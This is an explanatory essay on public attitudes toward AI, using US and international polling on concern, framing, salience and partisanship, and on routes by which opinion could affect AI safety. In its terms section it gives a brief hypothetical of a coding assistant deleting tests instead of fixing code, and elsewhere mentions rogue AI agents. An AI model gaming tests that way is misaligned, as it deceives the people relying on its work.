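# How public attitudes toward AI affect AI safety: optimism, fear and the choice of which story to tell

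## How opinions about AI could change whether AI turns out safe

Public attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) are what people believe about the technology, how they feel about it and how ready they are to act on those beliefs and feelings. These attitudes can affect AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because the companies and governments that make decisions about AI depend on the public. As Dreksler, Clare and colleagues point out in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (2025), the public will use AI systems, feel their effects and elect the politicians who govern AI.

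Campaigners and researchers disagree about whether people who want AI to turn out safe should spread warnings, spread hope, or do neither. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors to the AI safety movement spent about a decade mainly funding efforts to persuade elite institutions. Some groups have since turned to the general public, including ControlAI, which sponsored an episode of the YouTube programme SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, writing in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, argues that exaggerated fears of AI cause real harm. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues in *From catastrophic to concrete* for talking about near-term harms, such as lost jobs, instead of extinction. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) comes closest to favouring neither warnings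 nor hope. It describes attempts to control public narratives as unachievable and undesirable, and recommends open discussion of uncertainty and a wider range of storytellers.

Each of these answers rests on an assumption about what opinions do once people hold them.

### Terms

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out, or survives but permanently loses control of its future. A large asteroid could bring about extinction; a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be a permanent loss of control. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. A small example would be a coding assistant that is supposed to repair a program until it passes its tests, and deletes the tests instead. In a far more capable system, with access to money, laboratories or weapons, a fault of the same kind could become an existential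 risk. (It is not the only danger. A perfectly obedient system could carry out a terrible order.)

Dreksler, Law and colleagues, in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), divide an attitude into what people think about something, how they feel about it and how they act. These parts can conflict. A commuter may think that self-driving taxis are safer than human drivers, feel uneasy in one, and take it anyway because it is cheap. Across 189 opinion studies from 2014 to 2023, 88% of the questions dealt with knowledge and beliefs, 7% with behaviour and only 4% with emotions. There is therefore much more evidence from those years on what people believed about AI than on their feelings of fear and hope.

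A narrative is a simple story about what AI is, where it is heading and who is to blame or thank. In the familiar narrative "The robots are coming for our jobs", AI is a rival worker, the future is unemployment, and the employer who buys the machines is to blame.

Framing means presenting the same matter in different words or with a different emphasis, which can change people's answers. Patients may decide differently about an operation if a surgeon tells them that 90 in 100 people survive it than if the surgeon says that 10 in 100 die, though the fact is the same. Poll results can be framed too. Dreksler, Law and colleagues cite a British government survey in which 28% of respondents saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the risks and benefits were equal. Reporting only the first two figures emphasizes that pessimists outnumber optimists two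 to one, while including the third shows that the largest group was neither.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whatever their opinion of it. Alex Kustov and James Dennison, in an explainer for the political science website Good Authority (2024), give the example of a hot summer with wildfires, which can lead voters to set aside their worries about crime or health care even though neither has improved. Salience also helps explain why majorities do not always get their way. Polls in the United States show majority support for gun control, but bills meet fierce opposition from smaller groups who vote, donate and protest on that one issue. A public that mildly dislikes AI may therefore have less influence on policy than a minority for whom AI is the most important issue.

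### Four routes from attitudes to safety

Public opinion can affect AI safety most obviously through politics and company behaviour. Voters who worry about AI may elect politicians who regulate it, and a company that fears losing customers or staff may test its systems more carefully. The same worry can also lead to bad rules, or to good rules that address the wrong danger.

Attitudes toward AI can also set groups against each other. If one political party becomes associated with fear of AI and its rival with enthusiasm, or if two countries each see the other's labs as the threat, they will find it harder to agree on safety rules that would benefit both. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, warns the European left against importing a culture war in which the left is identified with fear and the right with the future.

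Opinions about AI could also affect safety through the text that developers train their models on. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict a very large body of text, including novels, news stories and forum posts about AI. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that models behave badly partly because this text describes AI behaving badly.

Finally, attitudes affect how people treat AI systems and whether people can keep promises to them. Suppose a government offers an advanced system something it wants in return for good behaviour. If voters regard all such systems as enemies, the next government may cancel the deal, and a system that can foresee this has little reason to accept it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that safe AI requires understanding how humans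 perceive and coexist with digital minds, as well as technical work.

The same message may improve safety through one route and harm it through another. A frightening film could persuade voters to demand safety tests, but also add another murderous computer to the text used to train the next model. The routes also depend on different people. Millions of people's opinions count in an election, including those of people who never write about AI. Pretraining uses only what people have written, and those who write a great deal about AI are hardly typical of the public. Even a complete set of opinion polls would therefore leave much unknown about how public attitudes affect AI safety.

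The Royal Society's document, which came out of four workshops in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 researchers, journalists, policymakers and others, describes how policymakers respond to a story because it resonates with the public or come to believe it themselves. Fiction can also end up in official documents. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, notes in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that a US Navy report of about 100 pages referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he invented as a storytelling device.

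The workshops looked at nuclear power as a precedent. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who headed the American atomic energy agency, promised electricity "too cheap to meter". Progress fell short of such hopes, and decades later people still cited the promise as an example of hype. Some participants thought fear had some benefit, because it helped make safety part of the working culture of nuclear research. The debate over genetically modified crops absorbed wider disputes about globalisation and corporate power, which could draw attention away from the crops' actual risks and benefits. These accounts are the recollections of people who took part in those debates. They make it plausible that hype can backfire and that fear can be useful, but they don't show how often either happens.

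### Four hopes and their matching fears

It might seem that a communicator can simply choose between a hopeful and a frightening account of AI. Work by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal at the University of Cambridge suggests that the two are hard to separate. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a parallel fear:

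- *Immortality*, the hope for a much longer life, goes with *inhumanity*, the fear of losing one's identity along the way.
- *Ease*, a life free of work, goes with *obsolescence*, the fear of becoming redundant.
- *Gratification*, in which AI fulfils one's desires, goes with *alienation*, in which people no longer need each other.
- *Dominance*, or power over others, goes with *uprising*, in which the machines turn against their makers.

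Whether a hope about AI turns into its corresponding fear depends on control. In the description of a Cambridge lecture, Dihal explains that the imagined machines need humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and that those same qualities give them the autonomy to choose otherwise. For instance, a machine soldier good enough to win a war unaided would also be a formidable enemy. This is close to the worry about misalignment, but Cave and Dihal were classifying what people imagine, and they warn that such perceptions may be quite detached from the real technology.

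Cave and Dihal then tested the scheme on the British public with Kate Coughlan of the BBC in *Scary Robots* (2019). They showed 1,078 members of an online market research panel one sentence for each hope and fear, in random order and without labelling any as good or bad. Respondents said whether they had heard each idea before, then rated it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited) and rated on a similar scale how likely it was to come true. In the table, the three lowest scores on the first scale count as "concerned" and the three highest as "excited", and the likelihood columns follow the same rule.

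| Narrative | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease (hope) | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification (hope) | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation (fear) | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
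| Dominance (hope) | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Uprising (fear) | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Dominance did badly, perhaps because respondents read about smarter weapons. For gratification, they read that AI might become "the perfect friend", always there to listen, and almost three times as many were concerned as excited. Cave and colleagues infer that many people reacted to the situation described rather than to the cheerful wording. If they are right, hopeful framing can have only a limited effect.

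When asked in an open question to describe AI to a friend, 25% of those who answered mentioned robots, and 7.7% expressed anxiety instead of, or along with, an explanation. One answer, "scary robots", gave the paper its title. The survey also found that 61.8% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did, and others thought nobody in charge would ask them ("Who is going to ask me?" wrote one). Fear may well have a different political effect in people who feel powerless than in people who expect to be heard, and a poll that measures only fear cannot distinguish the two groups.

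The figures need some care. The researchers invited the whole panel of more than 20,000 people, and roughly one in twenty took part. Those who did may have been especially interested in the subject, which weighting by age or gender cannot correct. Concern and excitement were opposite ends of one scale, so people who felt both strongly could not report it. The sentence for obsolescence included relationships and socialising, an oversight that blurred it with alienation. The sentence for uprising described computers becoming "more powerful than us" but didn't mention rebellion, so the 45% who were concerned were not all picturing a war with machines.

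The survey covers one country and predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so few respondents could have held a real conversation with an AI system. Its percentages should not be combined with recent American ones to show a trend, because the questions and populations differ. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026), for example, cites a June 2026 survey in which 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. The pairing of hopes with fears remains more useful than the percentages, because it describes the structure of the stories and does not depend on how many people believed them in a given year.

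### Why mood and policy can move together by coincidence

Cave and Dihal argue that such perceptions can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI. This causal claim is much harder to establish than the percentages above. Suppose that concern about AI rises for a year and a parliament then passes an AI law. Public concern may have caused the law. But an accident or a startling new product could have alarmed voters and legislators separately, in which case the law would have passed even if voters had stayed calm. Or politicians who already wanted a law may have talked about the dangers for months and made the public worry. Kustov and Dennison describe the same problem for news coverage, because journalists can make an issue salient but also write about what their audience already cares about.

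Cause and effect are hard to separate for individuals as well. In a 2023 survey of US adults, the Sentience Institute, a research group, found that exposure to AI narratives was among the most consistent predictors of attitudes toward AI. The same correlation would appear whether the stories changed people's minds or people who already had strong views about AI sought out the stories.

An experiment can test whether a message changes attitudes toward AI. If researchers show a warning to a random half of a group and something neutral to the rest, any later difference in attitudes beyond chance must come from the warning. But this doesn't show whether the changed attitudes lead to action. Dreksler, Law and colleagues caution that a person's support for a use of AI does not show an intention to use it, and that opposition reveals little about whether the person will act on it politically. Researchers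 also can't randomly assign attitudes to whole countries, so they have to study the effect of public attitudes on law or company policy with weaker evidence: the order of events, comparisons between similar places, and records of what decision-makers were responding to.

The absence of a correlation doesn't prove much either, because a company may delay a product to avoid public anger, which then never appears in polls.

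## What Americans think of AI, 2021 to 2026

Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organisation in Washington, has asked US adults six times since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. People in some other countries and many people who build AI are more hopeful than the US public.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
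|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost the whole rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when the "more concerned" share rose 14 points in less than eight months. Over the same months, the middle answer fell ten points and excitement fell five. ChatGPT had come out about two weeks before the December survey, so Americans had seen half a year of news about chatbots by the next one. ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause of the rise, but well-known researchers and company heads also publicly warned about AI in the first half of 2023, and Pew's question didn't cover people's reasons for their answers.

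Pew changed the wording once. In 2021 it began with a short definition of AI as computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. This may have made respondents think of a less threatening technology than the words "artificial intelligence" alone would. The change in wording can't explain the jump, because Pew had already removed the definition by December 2022.

The total has hardly moved since 2023. The June 2026 survey covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, so a result of 52% could mean a true figure anywhere from about 50% to 54%. The differences between 50%, 51% and 52% are therefore too small to interpret. The answer options also don't record how strongly people feel, so someone who was slightly uneasy about AI in 2023 and badly frightened by it in 2026 would have given Pew the same answer both times.

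### Age, jobs and party

The overall share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed flat, but it rose in one age group and fell in another. The table gives the share for each group, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
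| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern among adults under 30 rose 16 points in two years and reached a majority for the first time in 2026. Their excitement fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%. Pew's commentary focuses on young adults, but concern fell among people aged 50 to 64, by three to five points in every survey after 2023, which helps explain why the total stayed level. The figures for each age group are less precise than the total because they come from smaller samples, but both trends continued across several surveys, which chance alone would rarely produce.

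Americans have also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In June 2026, 71% of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024, while the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%.

Worry about work probably contributes to young adults' general unease about AI, but the 50-to-64 group gives reason not to rely on that explanation too much. The share of that group expecting job losses rose slightly, from 69% to 72%, over the same two years in which its overall concern fell by nine points. Young adults also have other concerns. According to Pew, they are the age group most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally, and they largely expect it to make connection and creativity harder to find.

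Fewer people fear for their own jobs. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers in a Gallup poll worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Gallup asked only workers, and asked about technology in general, so its figure is not directly comparable with Pew's 71%. But the gap suggests that many Americans see AI as a threat to other people's work.

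Democrats have become more worried about AI than Republicans. In both 2021 and 2023, Republicans were the more worried party by about 15 points, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the parties were nearly level, with 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans more concerned than excited. Roser reports that in Pew's 2026 survey the figures were 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans.

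The change of president in January 2025 may explain why the parties have converged. The Trump administration has promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight, and voters' opinion of a president may affect their opinion of a technology he promotes. The Washington Times (2026) draws this connection in an article about an Axios Harris poll, in which 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a February survey in which Democrats had become less confident than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively. This shift would make sense if people judge a regulator partly by who runs it. The timing is consistent with an effect of the change of president, but the parties could have begun to converge before the election, and Pew did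 not ask people why they had changed their minds.

About half of Americans agree with neither major party on AI. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a July survey of 3,554 adults about twelve policy areas. On AI, 22% agreed with the Democratic Party, 23% with the Republican Party and 51% with neither. The next highest share agreeing with neither party was 33%, on the budget deficit. Concern about AI now has a partisan tilt, but neither party has won the public over to a policy.

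### Five surveys with different questions

Pew's way of asking is one of many, and a single question can mislead, so Roser, who founded Our World in Data, compared five American surveys from 2026. All five used probability samples, drawing people at random from the whole population. Quinnipiac University dialled random telephone numbers, and the other four pollsters used online panels recruited at random, mostly by post.

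Roser left out the many polls that use panels anyone can join. To show how these polls can go wrong, he cites one in which a fifth of the American respondents under 30 endorsed the claim that the Holocaust was a myth. Only 3% did so when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel.

| Survey | Dates (2026) | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
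| Gallup and Bentley University | May 4–11 | 3,270 | 9% positive, with a middle answer on offer |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | More negative answers than positive |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | 3,488 | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post | October 9–13 | 2,545 | 17% "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

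Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every survey, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the question. The ratio was more than five to one in Pew's figures and about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

Much of this difference probably arises because Pew offers a middle answer, "equally both", which more than a third of respondents choose, while Quinnipiac asks people to choose between more harm and more good. The negative share is similar in both surveys (52% in Pew and 55% in Quinnipiac), but the positive share is 9% in Pew and 34% in Quinnipiac. Many people who would choose "equally both" seem to lean towards the positive side when they don't have that option. The comparison is imperfect because Pew asks about feelings and Quinnipiac about expected effects on people's day-to-day lives, and a person can expect AI to be useful without being excited by it. To isolate the effect of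 the middle option, a pollster would have to ask the same question with it for a random half of the sample and without it for the rest.

People can frame these results very differently without saying anything false. A campaigner against AI can write that only one American in eleven is more excited than concerned, while a technology company can write that a third of Americans expect AI to do them more good than harm. But neither could honestly claim that positive views outnumber negative ones.

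### Human survival and the pace of development

In September 2026, after prominent warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults on September 24–27, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

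The two largest groups add up to 73%. This figure measures concern, which depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. It does not show that 73% of Americans expect AI to wipe out humanity, or that the average American puts the chance at 73%. A homeowner can be very concerned about fire, and insure against it, while believing that the house will almost certainly never burn down. Two people who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% could truthfully give Quinnipiac opposite answers, one because 2% of eight billion lives is 160 million, and the other because a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe seems reasonably safe. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely but unavoidable might even have stopped worrying about it.

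There is direct evidence that people can be concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely. In Cave and colleagues' British survey, 51% were concerned that people might stop needing each other, but only 18% thought it likely. To learn what probability Americans attach to extinction, a pollster would have to ask them for one, and even then some would say "50%" to mean that they had no idea. Roser reads the Quinnipiac result as showing that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and the result can't support much more than that.

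The 73% also does not show how this fear ranks against others, because a person can be very concerned about many things at once. In the same poll, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. A message about rogue machines therefore addresses what most Americans consider the lesser worry, even if they share it.

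Three polls from the same month dealt with the speed of AI development, and each asked about it differently:

- **Quinnipiac** offered four statements about what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down.
- **AP-NORC**, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, asked whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives the results as 64% "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". They apparently come from the September survey by AP-NORC (2026), which reached 2,140 adults on September 24–28 and has a margin of error of 2.9 points.
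- **CBS News** published its poll on September 18. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) sums up the result as a public that wants to slow AI development but not stop it. The respondents were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs, and most feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Quinnipiac's two cautious answers drew a combined 77%, well above AP-NORC's 64%, but the questions differ enough to explain the gap. "Too fast" is a judgement about the present, while "slow down" is an instruction to companies, and Quinnipiac's strictest option applied only until safety could be evaluated, which makes it easier to accept. In both the Quinnipiac and CBS polls, slowing was more popular than stopping. A campaign for a permanent halt would ask for more than most people want, and AP-NORC's 8% support for faster progress is too low for a company to claim public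 enthusiasm for it.

It is easy to agree to slow AI development when a question mentions no drawbacks. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The question mentioned that one drawback, but not lost growth or a Chinese lead. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. But respondents rated each aim separately, so they never had to give up one for another.

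Democrats and Republicans differ much more on the speed of AI development than on general concern about AI. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. That gap is about 25 points, while the gap on Pew's question about general concern was seven. President Trump has opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, so answering a question about speed comes close to saying whether one agrees with him.

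Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed for its article, expressed several attitudes at once. His main worry was that people would lose their jobs, himself included, and he imagined a train of self-driving trucks running day and night. He then brought up the film *Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI was heading. Most of Cave and colleagues' British respondents had said much the same about their own lack of control.

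### Whether AI decides votes

People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still vote based on food prices. The questions above do not measure how important AI is to Americans relative to other issues, and questions that do measure this give a very different impression of how much AI matters to them.

Gallup (2026) asks a sample of adults every month to name the most important problem facing the country. Interviewers offer no list, so AI counts only if a respondent thinks of it. The nearest category, "advancement of computers/technology", drew 1% in April 2026 and less than half a percent in every other month from January to July. In July, among 1,200 adults, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 28% some economic problem and 12% immigration. The category may miss some worry about AI, since a person who fears losing a job to a chatbot might answer "jobs". But unemployment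 and jobs together never drew more than 3% in those months, so AI would still have been a minor issue even if all those answers had been about it.

Daniller and colleagues report that Pew got a similar result from another open-ended question in July. Among registered voters, 29% most wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about the economy. Government ethics and reform came next with 9%, then immigration with 7% and health care with 5%. AI did not reach 4%, the lowest share Pew listed.

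The figures are much higher when the pollster brings AI up. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on October 8–12, as EconoTimes reports, 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote. But respondents could choose many issues, and 85% chose the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. Other pre-election polls rank the same issues highest. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reports that 84% of registered voters call the economy very important to their vote, and Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, lists the economy, health care and the Iran war as the leading priorities.

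A third of adults agree that AI matters when someone mentions it, but less than half a percent name it unprompted as the most important issue. Both are defensible measures of how much AI matters to voters, and a politician deciding whether to spend scarce time on it would want to know both.

It is harder to tell whether AI has become more important as a voting issue. The unprompted Gallup answers show no rise between January and July 2026, but they predate the September warnings about rogue agents. The 35% from October has no earlier figure to compare it with. On this evidence, AI went into the November midterm elections as a secondary issue for a substantial minority and the main issue for very few, even though concern had been widespread in Pew's series for three years.

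Data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI systems, may be an exception. Quinnipiac found 72% of adults against building one in their own community and 21% in favour, and 30% of registered voters told Gallup in October that data centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress. A nearby building site is harder to ignore than a risk in the news. But residents may object to a data centre because of electricity bills or noise and have no view about rogue AI, so the 30% doesn't measure how many people vote on AI safety.

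## Why some countries and groups are more hopeful than others

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Between April and July 2026, Gallup and Microsoft surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) concludes that optimism outweighs concern across these countries, although worry is high in the West.

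Antipov (2026) reports in *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* that in the median country, 72% of people who had heard of AI felt at least one positive emotion about it and 41% felt at least one negative emotion. Positive emotions were more common than negative ones in 34 countries; the exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. China (90%), Singapore (89%) and Kenya (87%) had the highest shares of people with positive emotions. Worry was most common in the United States (74%), followed by the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), the United Kingdom (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%).

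Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West", because an average of 29% of people in those seven wealthy countries use AI daily, compared with 17% in the other 30. The label may be too broad, since English is a main or official language in six of the seven countries, and Diego-Rosell told Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that he had not yet seen results for Germany or France. In a YouGov poll, 37% of Spaniards had a positive view of AI and 21% a negative one, while Britons and Americans leaned clearly negative. But language can't be the whole explanation, because Singapore's government and schools work mainly in English.

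Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, shows a similar pattern, with Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% of respondents expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. Worldwide, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous rose to 52%. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points, though excitement there also rose by two points.

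Hope and worry about AI can rise together in the same country because many people feel both. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that, in a 47-country survey, 68% of respondents were optimistic and 61% were worried. These figures add up to 129%, so at least 29% of respondents were both.

A person's nationality doesn't reveal much about their views on AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from 29 countries about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and the rest came from differences between people in the same country. Still, the national averages differed widely. About 43% of Finns worried that machines would take over many human jobs, compared with 82% of Filipinos.

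The Philippines also had the highest concern about driverless cars and robotic surgery, so Southeast Asia is not uniformly hopeful. The Japanese were comfortable with both, though they were consistently among the least likely to agree with the AI Index's statements about AI. A country's rank depends on the question, and perhaps on the year, since the 29 national surveys were done at various times between late 2022 and early 2026.

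### Use, trust and expected gains

If using AI made people comfortable with it, daily users should worry less than others. They do, as Antipov's figures for two of the worried countries show:

| Share worried about AI | Daily users | Less frequent users | Never used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% |

But AI use explains little of the difference between countries. American daily users are about as likely to worry as Dutch people overall. If every American became a daily user and felt as today's daily users do, the United States would still rank at or near the top for worry. Singapore has the highest share of daily users, 46%, and is one of the most hopeful countries.

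The comparison also depends on whose use researchers measure. Microsoft estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in developed countries used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4% in developing countries (The Star, *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, 2026). But Stanford HAI reports that more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Egypt and two Gulf states use AI at work at least semiregularly, compared with 58% globally. Egypt is also one of the three countries where Gallup found negative feelings more common.

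Even within a country, the link between using AI and being comfortable with it is only a correlation. Diego-Rosell called causality "the biggest unanswered question" in the study, because people who already trust AI may be more willing to use it. The same problem affects *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), a survey of 1,330 Americans conducted in May 2024. It found that concern varied with experience of tools such as ChatGPT, trust in science, caution about innovation, and gender.

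Trust in government fits the international pattern better. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in the AI Index, where the average was 54%. Trust was much higher in Indonesia (76%) and Singapore (81% in the text, though a chart caption gives 91%). Pew Research Center found the same link among individuals in its 2025 survey of 25 countries. People who were more enthusiastic about AI tended to have more trust in their own country to regulate it.

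However, American party politics suggests that greater trust in government does not always come with less worry about AI. In Pew's 2025 data, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Yet the two parties were almost equally concerned about AI that year, which would be surprising if that trust strongly reduced worry. Causation may also run the other way, since people who see little danger in AI need less from a regulator and so may trust it more easily. There is less evidence about trust in companies. Palm and colleagues cite one study in which Americans with more trust in technology corporations preferred to let them regulate themselves, but that preference does not show that they were hopeful about AI.

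Expected economic gain is another plausible explanation. In Singapore, 77% of people who had heard of AI thought it would help their country, compared with 36% in the United States. GZERO Media describes a June 2026 poll in which people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and links this to fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs. Rich countries have more office jobs to lose, and people in poorer countries may hope AI will give them medical or legal advice they could not otherwise afford.

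This explanation has two problems. Expecting AI to help one's country is part of being hopeful about it, so the correlation may show little more than that hopeful people give hopeful answers to both questions. People in emerging economies also expect job losses. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs across a 37-country Pew survey, though concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income countries. The pattern may even be reversed within countries. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), 70% of higher-income workers said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 54% of workers in low-income households.

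### Age, personality and news

Countries with younger populations tend to be more excited about AI. The Nation's *UAE tops world for generative AI use as Singapore follows close behind* puts excitement at 80% in Indonesia, 75% in Malaysia and 67% in India, all of which have a median age under 35. But some Asian countries with older populations are more excited than their age would predict. Most young countries are also poorer than Japan or the Netherlands, which makes it hard to separate the effect of age from that of income.

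Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that older adults were more likely than younger ones to feel mainly concerned about AI, as were women, people with less education and people who used the internet less. But age does not reliably predict concern, since Americans under 30 have recently become more concerned than those aged 50 to 64.

Personality may help explain why two people in the same country disagree. In *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, Hedrih (2026) describes a study in which neurotic and lonely people viewed AI less favourably, while agreeable, sociable and self-confident people viewed it more favourably. Someone who worries about many things will probably worry about AI too. The results don't show that loneliness makes people fear AI. Personality changes slowly, so it can't explain the sudden jump in American concern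 in 2023.

A whole country may be anxious for reasons unrelated to AI. Diego-Rosell suggested to Gault that this might explain the negative feelings in Egypt and Palestine, but stressed that Gallup's data cannot separate feelings about AI from people's wider circumstances.

Gault instead points to American news coverage, including company insiders' warnings that AI could kill everyone. This is conjecture, and the timing fits only partly. Gallup finished its interviews in July, so the warnings of September 2026 can't have affected the results. Ipsos found a sudden shift in attitudes between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the arrival of ChatGPT, and not much change since. But news about ChatGPT reached many countries at once, so it doesn't by itself explain why some remained more hopeful than others. To test the effect of coverage, researchers would need to compare what people in each country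 had read or watched with how their attitudes changed afterwards.

There is even less evidence on how attitudes spread from one person to another. Most of these surveys interview unconnected people once, so they can't show why two friends both fear AI. One may have persuaded the other, both may have watched the same film, or they may have become friends because they think alike. Bautista and colleagues found that most variation lies within countries, which counts against a single national mood spreading to everyone but is compatible with attitudes spreading through families, workplaces or political parties. A better study would follow a network of friends for months, give a random few of them a message about AI, and test whether the others changed their minds.

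### A study that found Americans optimistic

The study Hedrih describes is *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, by the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. "P(doom)" usually means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Guingrich and Graziano used the term more broadly, for extremely negative attitudes toward AI, and concluded that most Americans reject such attitudes and are more optimistic. Large polls of the American public, however, tend to find more pessimism than optimism.

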